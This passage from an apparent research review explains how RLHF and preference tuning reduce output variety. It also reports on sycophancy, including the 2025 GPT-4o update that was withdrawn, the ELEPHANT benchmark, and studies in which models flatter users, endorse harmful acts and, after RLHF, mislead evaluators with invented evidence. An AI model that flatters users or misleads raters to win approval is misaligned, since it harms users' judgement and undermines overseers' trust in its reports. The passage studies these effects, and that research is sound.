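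The study measured variety by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. The first measure counted distinct sequences of words. The second used a separate model to represent each answer as a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and took the average distance between answers. The third checked how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other. None of the measures depended on next-token probabilities.

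RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt compared with supervised fine-tuning. On some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike. But RLHF produced better answers, as judged by GPT-4, and generalised better to unfamiliar material, such as news articles for a model trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues concluded that current methods trade variety for generalisation, and left open whether the trade-off is fundamental.

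Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, later read the result more narrowly, concluding that RLHF reduced variety in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in the instruction task. One possible reason is that the supervised model for that task had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which was itself tuned with RLHF, so there may have been little variety left to lose. The original study also compared RLHF with supervised models, so its main result leaves out any variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

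### Approved answers and added biases, 2024 and 2025

Tuned models' answers also shifted towards what people approve of. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits and varied how many questions the models saw at once. Seeing more questions makes it easier to infer that the task is a personality test, and the models then gave more flattering answers, appearing more extraverted and less neurotic. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A shift of 1.20 would take an average person past about 88% of the population.

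Reversing the wording of the questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't fully explain it. People also present themselves favourably in questionnaires, and a base model could learn to do so from their text. Finding the effect in finished assistants therefore doesn't show that preference-based fine-tuning caused it.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and looked for the source of the differences. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. This is a normative bias, a shift towards how people are supposed to act rather than how they do. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did when a choice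 set costs and benefits against a moral rule.

In a second experiment, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so they reversed their advice when the question was reworded. A model that says "no" both to acting and to not acting is not expressing any moral view. The last of the four studies compared models with and without fine-tuning, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots. That comparison tested fine-tuning as a whole, so it does not show whether the use of human preferences caused the biases.

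Tuning can also make a model less rational in some ways. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined three biases known from research on people. The decoy effect is a change of preference between two options when someone adds a third, clearly inferior one. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure outcome over a probable one, and belief bias is the tendency to accept a faulty argument because its conclusion is believable. All three were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4. Tuning can therefore make a model more altruistic than people in one test and more prone to human errors in another.

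### Which stage removes the variety, 2024 to 2026

Two studies of the training stages support the distinction that the commenter on Janus's work drew. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, followed a series of models through controlled training. It reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers given after tuning had the same meaning.

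The stage at which answers lose the most variety differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model, called Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Think lost most of its variety in the supervised stage, whereas Instruct lost most of it during DPO. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the variety of Think's answers. The paper suggests that the breadth of the supervised examples determines how much variety survives that stage.

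Some of this loss is harmless. After supervised fine-tuning, Think kept only 36% of the base model's variety on a set of school math problems, where it was right 92% of the time. On harder geometry problems, where it was right half the time, it kept 54%. When most answers to a problem are correct, they naturally resemble one another. An opinion poll has no correct answer, so the same loss there makes a model less faithful to how people really answer.

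Skobelev and colleagues provide further evidence that the examples matter. They measured the probability that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the same probability for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On three social surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Supervised fine-tuning on enough real survey responses brought all four close to 1. Imitation therefore does not inherently narrow answers. Its effect depends on the model and on the number and variety of examples, so a model trained on uniform, polished answers will reproduce their uniformity.

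Narrowing persisted in late 2026. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories in four languages and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Without countermeasures, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. When the researchers banned the overused names, the models concentrated on new ones, much as Janus's edited replies had returned to their old endings. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring combination, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's tuning data.

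## Why the training objective concentrates answers, 2022 to 2026

The experiments showed that tuned models give narrower answers than base models, but not whether a flawless training run would also narrow them. Theoretical work since 2022 suggests that it often would. Narrowing can come from the objective developers choose, the raters' preferences, or the way the algorithm optimizes the objective, and fixing one of these may not fix the others.

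### The penalty as a choice of target

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe how a model trained without a KL penalty ends up giving only the highest-scoring answer, which they call distribution collapse. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and an exhaustive search of all possible answers.

The KL penalty changes what training aims for. Write π* for the exact solution given earlier, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). The objective can then be rearranged as

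E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the objective is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to π*. The penalty slows the model's drift from its starting point, and it also determines the distribution the model is trained towards.

Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian inference, a method of updating beliefs based on evidence. The reference model is the prior belief and exp(r/β) is the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, a June 2026 paper on AI agents, still relies on this equivalence.

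This reading helps distinguish a wrong target from training that fails to reach its target. Korbak and colleagues credited the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety, which is plausible for some rewards. For instance, developers who only want to rule out swearing can choose a target that removes every answer with a swear word and leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. The target can be much narrower when the reward is learned from comparisons.

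### A split of 60 to 40

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. Disagreement on this scale is ordinary. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The ratio of the two answers in the target is then

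π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × 1.5^(1/β)

The table shows the resulting split between A and B for three reference models.

| Reference model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 | 98/2 |
| 80/20 | 86/14 | 99.6/0.4 |
| 20/80 | 27/73 | 94/6 |

Only one of the six targets matches the raters, the one with an even reference model and β = 1. Setting β to 0.1 raises the ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. With the 80/20 reference model, no value of β gives 60/40, because a very large β leaves the model near 80/20 and any smaller value moves it further towards A. With the 20/80 model, a β of about 0.23 would give 60/40, but developers normally set one β for all prompts.

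### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues proved the general result in 2024. They showed that standard RLHF does not reproduce raters' preferences even with an "oracle" reward model, one that represents those preferences exactly. Better preference data or a larger reward model therefore cannot fix the problem. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two answers all the probability, and the tuned model does the same. They also showed that replacing KL with another divergence from the same general family does not remove the reference model's influence.

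Stopping training early limits the damage but does not reliably help. A model that starts at 80/20 and heads for 86/14 moves further from 60/40 starting with the first step.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in Llama-2-7B by generating two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this, since a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. This also limits what the comparison shows about opinions, because people can express the same opinion in many ways, and one long wording can be very improbable even when the opinion is not.

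### A penalty that matches the raters

To correct the objective, Xiao and colleagues worked backwards from the split they wanted. Suppose a prompt has k possible answers with rewards r₁ to r_k, and the model gives them probabilities π₁ to π_k. Training maximises

Σ πᵢ [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)]

where R is an unknown function that replaces the KL penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative with respect to each πᵢ has the same value at the maximum:

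rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant

The desired probabilities are πᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/Σ exp(rⱼ), which means that rᵢ = log πᵢ + constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely they are spread. The corrected objective is therefore to maximise

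E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)]

In the example, its solution is 60/40 regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns to A and B. The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1 to give this split, because a larger weight would make it more even and a smaller one less even.

However, the reference model also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues applied the new objective to OPT-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the model produced unnatural text with a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so nearly all possible sequences are nonsense, and the entropy term rewards spreading probability over them too.

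Their solution, a conditional version, applies the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold α, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They trained models on the HH-RLHF comparisons and measured the KL divergence between each model's split over pairs of answers and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with the conditional version (β = 1, α = 0.3). For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 (β = 0.1, α = 0.5).

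These are improvements of 29% and 41%, but the remaining errors are large. A model that is certain of one answer when the reward model is evenly split scores 0.69. The conditional version also did not make the answers more varied. Their measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 in the Llama model and from 1.85 to 1.71 in the OPT model, while their average length more than doubled in both.

Even a perfect result on this measure would not guarantee that a model's answers match the distribution of people's own answers. Comparisons record which answer people would rather read, which may differ from the answer they would give. Most raters might favor a patient response to an insult, although most people would not write one. Xiao and colleagues limit the method to questions of opinion or taste, which have no single correct answer.

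### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers have blamed narrowing on the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence is asymmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), is large when the model puts probability where the target has little. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), is large when the model puts little probability where the target has more. Textbooks illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. Since RLHF uses reverse KL, switching to forward KL seems like an obvious way to preserve variety.

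GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* why this intuition misleads. The textbook picture depends on the bell curve being too simple to fit both peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, and a model flexible enough to fit the target exactly will learn that target under either divergence, so it will have only one peak if the target does.

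The second reason is that a forward KL penalty does not make training minimise the forward KL divergence from the old target. It produces a different target:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the 60/40 example, with an even reference model and β = 0.1, this formula gives an 89/11 split. That is less extreme than the 98/2 split under reverse KL, but still far from the raters' 60/40. At β = 0.001, answer A receives more than 99.8% of the probability under either penalty.

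A KL penalty weight (β) of 0.001 is common in practice, according to GX-Chen and colleagues. With reverse KL and a reference model that assigns two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Varied rewards and a weak penalty therefore give a target distribution with one peak, and a correctly trained model will have one peak too.

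Rewards from an automatic checker produce a different problem, since all correct answers usually receive the same reward. The rewards then cancel in the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, leaving only the reference model's ratio. If the reference model gives one correct solution nine times as often as another, the target does too at every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer solution more likely relative to the common one.

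*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still treats the choice of divergence as important, and describes alternatives to reverse KL as a neglected remedy for lost diversity in training with checkable rewards. The two positions are partly compatible, because a new penalty does change the target, as the move from 98/2 to 89/11 shows. *SAGE* (2026) summarises earlier efforts to remove, weaken or replace the reverse KL penalty. Many of them helped models find a correct answer in at least one of several attempts, but they often made training unstable, lowered accuracy on a single attempt or led models to exploit flaws in the reward.

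### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaving the penalty alone and adjusting the rewards. From the ratio formula, two answers are equally likely in the target when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

The less familiar answer needs a bonus that exactly offsets its lower starting probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers it picks an anchor z, normally the one most probable under the reference model, and gives every good answer y the new reward

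r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. When the new reward goes into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels, so all good answers have the same probability.

In a simple test, a 3-billion-parameter model had to produce 1 or 2 and received a reward of 1 for either answer. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, the model in many runs produced both about equally often and still followed the required format.

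A test on creative chat had less clear results. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. This average was 3.96 after training with a standard algorithm and 4.62 after training with MARA and a forward KL penalty. MARA also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But the average difference in meaning between answers was 0.193 with both methods, below the original 0.220.

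MARA aims for equal shares, so in the 60/40 example it would produce 50/50 if both answers passed the threshold. That suits someone who wants every good idea to appear, but it misrepresents how many people hold each view. The same algebra would yield 60/40 if the reward for each answer were β log(human share/π_ref), but developers would already need to know the human shares to set that reward.

### Raters' taste for typical text

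So far the raters' preferences have counted as given, and equally good answers have kept their original ratio. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in practice raters break such ties in favour of the more conventional answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tendency typicality bias, and model it as

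r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit and ε is noise. The middle term uses a base model's probability to measure how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. Some of this estimated bias may be justified, because the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised.

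Putting the biased reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the reference model's distribution much as a low temperature does. If the reference model gives two equally good answers 80% and 20% of the time, training with unbiased raters preserves that split for every β. With α = 0.57, the split becomes 90/10 at β = 1 and exceeds 99.9/0.1 at β = 0.1.

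These figures apply at best to one-token answers. The estimates of α come from per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the size of the effect on longer text is uncertain. Its direction is clear enough, and the effect gives one reason why tuned models produce less varied answers even for jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good.

### Verbalised sampling as a remedy and a test

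Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. A narrowed model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but its most likely reply to a request for five should be a list of different jokes, ideally with some resemblance to the range the base model learned.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. They measured variety by how much the answers differed in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The table gives averages across models.

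| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalised sampling roughly doubled variety for poems and jokes and raised it by more than half for stories. Most of the gain came from asking for a list, particularly with jokes. Human judges found the same pattern for jokes, rating the difference between two jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities.

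*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts further doubt on the value of the probabilities. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of those within 100 answers when the prompt simply asked for all valid answers, and 77.6% with the original verbalised sampling prompt. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 92.4% and 89.3%.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom a partner was trying to persuade to donate to the charity Save the Children, and compared the donations with those in 200 real conversations. Verbalised sampling brought the amounts closer to the human distribution, and the simulated people refused or changed their minds more often. GPT-4.1 with this prompt did about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real conversations from the same collection. The models' language remained more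 complex than that of the human participants.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This is good evidence that much of the variety is still in the model after tuning, but weaker evidence that typicality bias reduced variety in its answers, since a list could bring back variety lost for some other reason. The method also increased variety in models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, before any rater had compared answers. The list is also the model's description of possible answers, which may differ from how it answers when asked once.

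### How training departs from its target

The exact solution describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Real runs stop earlier, and some, like the final stage of Olmo 3, have no KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A deployed model's answers may therefore be more or less concentrated than the 98/2 split predicted from the objective.

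GX-Chen and colleagues' test with the numbers 1 and 2 suggests that training itself adds to narrowing. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target keeps whatever ratio the model started with. Most ordinary runs collapsed onto 1, which was more likely at the start, but the target cannot explain why some collapsed onto 2.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse an idealised model that adjusts the probabilities of a few possible outcomes in small, noise-free steps to raise its average reward. The ratio between outcomes i and j then changes over training time t according to

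d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same a, but the more likely one has the larger p and so gains faster. The more it gains, the larger its advantage becomes.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. According to the equation, when wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the two correct answers are at about 82% and 17%. The target of the penalised objective would keep them at their original ratio of three to two. In a real run, chance also affects which answer becomes more common, because the algorithm learns from a limited sample of answers. This could explain the runs that ended on 2.

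Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, even with KL regularisation. That is too strong for a penalised objective, because its optimum is π* and its pull towards the reference model grows as the ratio drifts. Their result applies most directly to training with a very weak penalty or none.

As a remedy, they divide each reward by the current frequency of the outcome, so that common outcomes no longer have an advantage. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm concentrated on one region and the modified algorithm found all four. In theory, the modified training settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards, so rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a 60/40 split. A Bradley-Terry reward model does not determine these proportions, because adding the same constant to every score would change them while fitting the raters' preferences equally well.

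## The GPT-4o update and the evidence that people prefer agreement, 2025 and 2026

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT had used for almost a year, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Earlier research had suggested that raters somewhat reward agreement, and OpenAI now attributed a failure in its main product partly to feedback from its own users. Meanwhile, researchers at Stanford University were measuring how often assistants approve of what users have done, and whether people like them better for it.

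### What OpenAI changed and why it shipped

When OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning, the reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

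OpenAI's second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an "early assessment" of the cause. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this result. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the frank reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If its weight rises to 40% and both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1, training to the exact solution of the penalised objective would make the frank reply about 55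 times more likely relative to the flattering one in the first case, and about 7 times less likely in the second. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions.

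OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it recognised that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

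OpenAI at first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some updates early. It committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality even when A/B tests looked good.

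Unlike the comparisons described in earlier sections, a thumbs-up usually comes from the person the reply has just flattered, whereas a paid rater can judge a conversation in which he or she has no stake. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but the company offered it after the fact. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it, keep everything else the same, and measure sycophancy in both versions. Neither account describes such a comparison. The A/B test can't isolate the effect of flattery either, because users who liked the new version may have liked its more recent knowledge and put up with the flattery.

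### ELEPHANT and the protection of self-image

The false sums and "Are you sure?" challenges of 2023 would not have caught a model that encourages someone's anger, because there is often no correct answer for it to give up. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such cases using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to maintain in company. A model can protect a user's face by approving of them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them.

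The benchmark divides social sycophancy into four behaviours. Validation means endorsing the user's feelings or perspective, and indirectness means hedging where clear advice is possible. Framing means accepting the assumptions in a question without examining them. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, the score is the average over prompts p of

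s_model(p) − s_human(p)

where s is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the model does it 50 percentage points more often than people. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and on 450 replies it agreed with the majority of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time for each behaviour.

The prompts include 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. On the advice requests, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies (compared with 22% for people), gave indirect answers in 84% (21% for people), and accepted the user's framing in 88% (60% for people). The table gives results for four of the models. Every row except the last is in percentage points above or below the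 human rate.

| Measure | Mean of 11 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice requests | +50 | +56 | +44 | +54 | +52 |
| Validation, posters at fault | +50 | +76 | +45 | +45 | −1 |
| Indirectness, posters at fault | +57 | +87 | +25 | +57 | +31 |
| Framing, posters at fault | +34 | +34 | +41 | +26 | −21 |
| Clears both parties to a conflict | 48% | 40% | 22% | 15% | 15% |

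The GPT-4o in the table is a release from November 2024, so social sycophancy was already common in that model months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The users who complained in April 2025 were reacting to an increase from a high level.

How much these gaps matter depends on the human baseline, which for the Reddit posts is the top-voted comments. Strangers wrote those comments for an audience that enjoys a blunt verdict, and a friend giving advice in private would probably be gentler. Some of what counts as validation is also harmless, such as telling a new mother that it is completely normal to find making friends awkward.

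The test of moral sycophancy avoids part of this difficulty by comparing a model with itself. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. The models then had to judge whether the writer of each version was at fault, with no other answer allowed. On average they cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs. A model answering at random would do so in 25%, so the result suggests that the models favour whoever is speaking. Someone who heard only the second party's account might well side with that party too, although Cheng and colleagues assume that people would never clear both. A low score can also be misleading, because a model that found everyone at fault would score zero.

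To look for a source of sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues applied the same labels to datasets of human and AI preferences. Among pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Indirectness appeared in 58% of preferred replies and 54% of rejected ones. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly small differences in 2023. The models accepted users' assumptions far more often than people did, but raters' choices in these datasets cannot explain this, because preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in framing.

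The team also used DPO to reduce validation, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which the preferred reply validated the user only where people had done so. The original model had validated users 59 points more often than people on the advice requests, while the retrained model did so 12 points less often than people on a held-out portion of them. The same algorithm can evidently add or remove validation, depending on the preferences used to train the model. Similar training against framing hardly helped.

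### Approval in quarrels, and what people thought of it

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested whether people discount social sycophancy. If they did, it would be a minor nuisance. The paper begins with another survey of 11 models and uses a simpler measure, the share of replies that endorse what the user did or plans to do. The share leaves out replies that neither endorse nor disapprove, which excludes most answers to general requests for advice.

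The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The underlying data indicate that this means percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points and more than twice the human rate. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed the user in 51% of cases and the human baseline was 0%, so no relative increase can be calculated. In its summary of the research, Stanford (2026) attributes the 49% to these two sets of prompts together, and 48 and 51 average about 49.

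The baseline is zero by construction, because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had found against the writer. Some individual readers may still have sided with the writer. The researchers report that the result held with other baselines, including the judgements of paid crowd workers. On a third set, of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. One statement proposed pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

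Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum, always as the person the forum had blamed. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct, then wrote to the other party. In the first experiment, the researchers also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

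The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varied style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
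| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Making amends included apologising, taking steps to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour. In the letters, 75% of the people who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Participants also trusted the competence and integrity of the sycophantic models more, by 6% to 9% in the first and third experiments.

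A warmer tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgement. Neither did believing that the advice came from a machine, although participants rated replies as better and more trustworthy when they thought a person had written them. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment approval had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

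Every participant met either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show whether approval made one group surer of itself or criticism made the other less sure. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral condition but found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have owed no apology. The live experiment does show that a model's verdict changes how people view their own conflicts. However, all its outcomes were intentions after a single session, and nobody checked whether the participants later made up with the other person.

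The ratings matter most for training. Each participant saw only one version and judged a conversation about their own position, which is close to what a ChatGPT user does when pressing a thumbs button. Because the kind of reply was assigned at random, the study could show that approval by itself raised the rated quality, which OpenAI's A/B test could not have shown. The increase in the live chat was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, but Itai Shapira and colleagues prove that even a slight preference can become a strong tendency after training.

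### Raters who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks whose answers can be checked, unlike advice about a quarrel. It reported that training on the choices of raters who miss errors made a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

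The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task on example answers and then optimised it with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, an answer earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. Human evaluators had three minutes for each answer to a question and ten for each program.

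Evaluators approved answers more often after RLHF, by 9.4 percentage points with the Arena reward model, 6.0 with the task-specific reward model and 14.3 in programming, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate in that setting rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Guessing between two options would have produced an error rate of 50%, so the model's arguments were misleading them. Some arguments contained invented evidence or cited only the passages that supported the answer.

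Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard practice, but that claim has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages to 482 tokens during training, so in most cases the model lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

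The critics reran the experiment with the Arena reward model, but they gave both models the full text, switched to a language model that could read it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, and the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

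In reply, the original team pointed out that common training software truncates text, and that real raters often have no time to check a long source. That defends the experiment as a study of poor supervision, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about a well-run pipeline, where the reward depends on material that both the model and the judge can consult. Chandna and colleagues still consider the general danger proven in products trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from feedback from hired annotators.

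### What developers report in 2026

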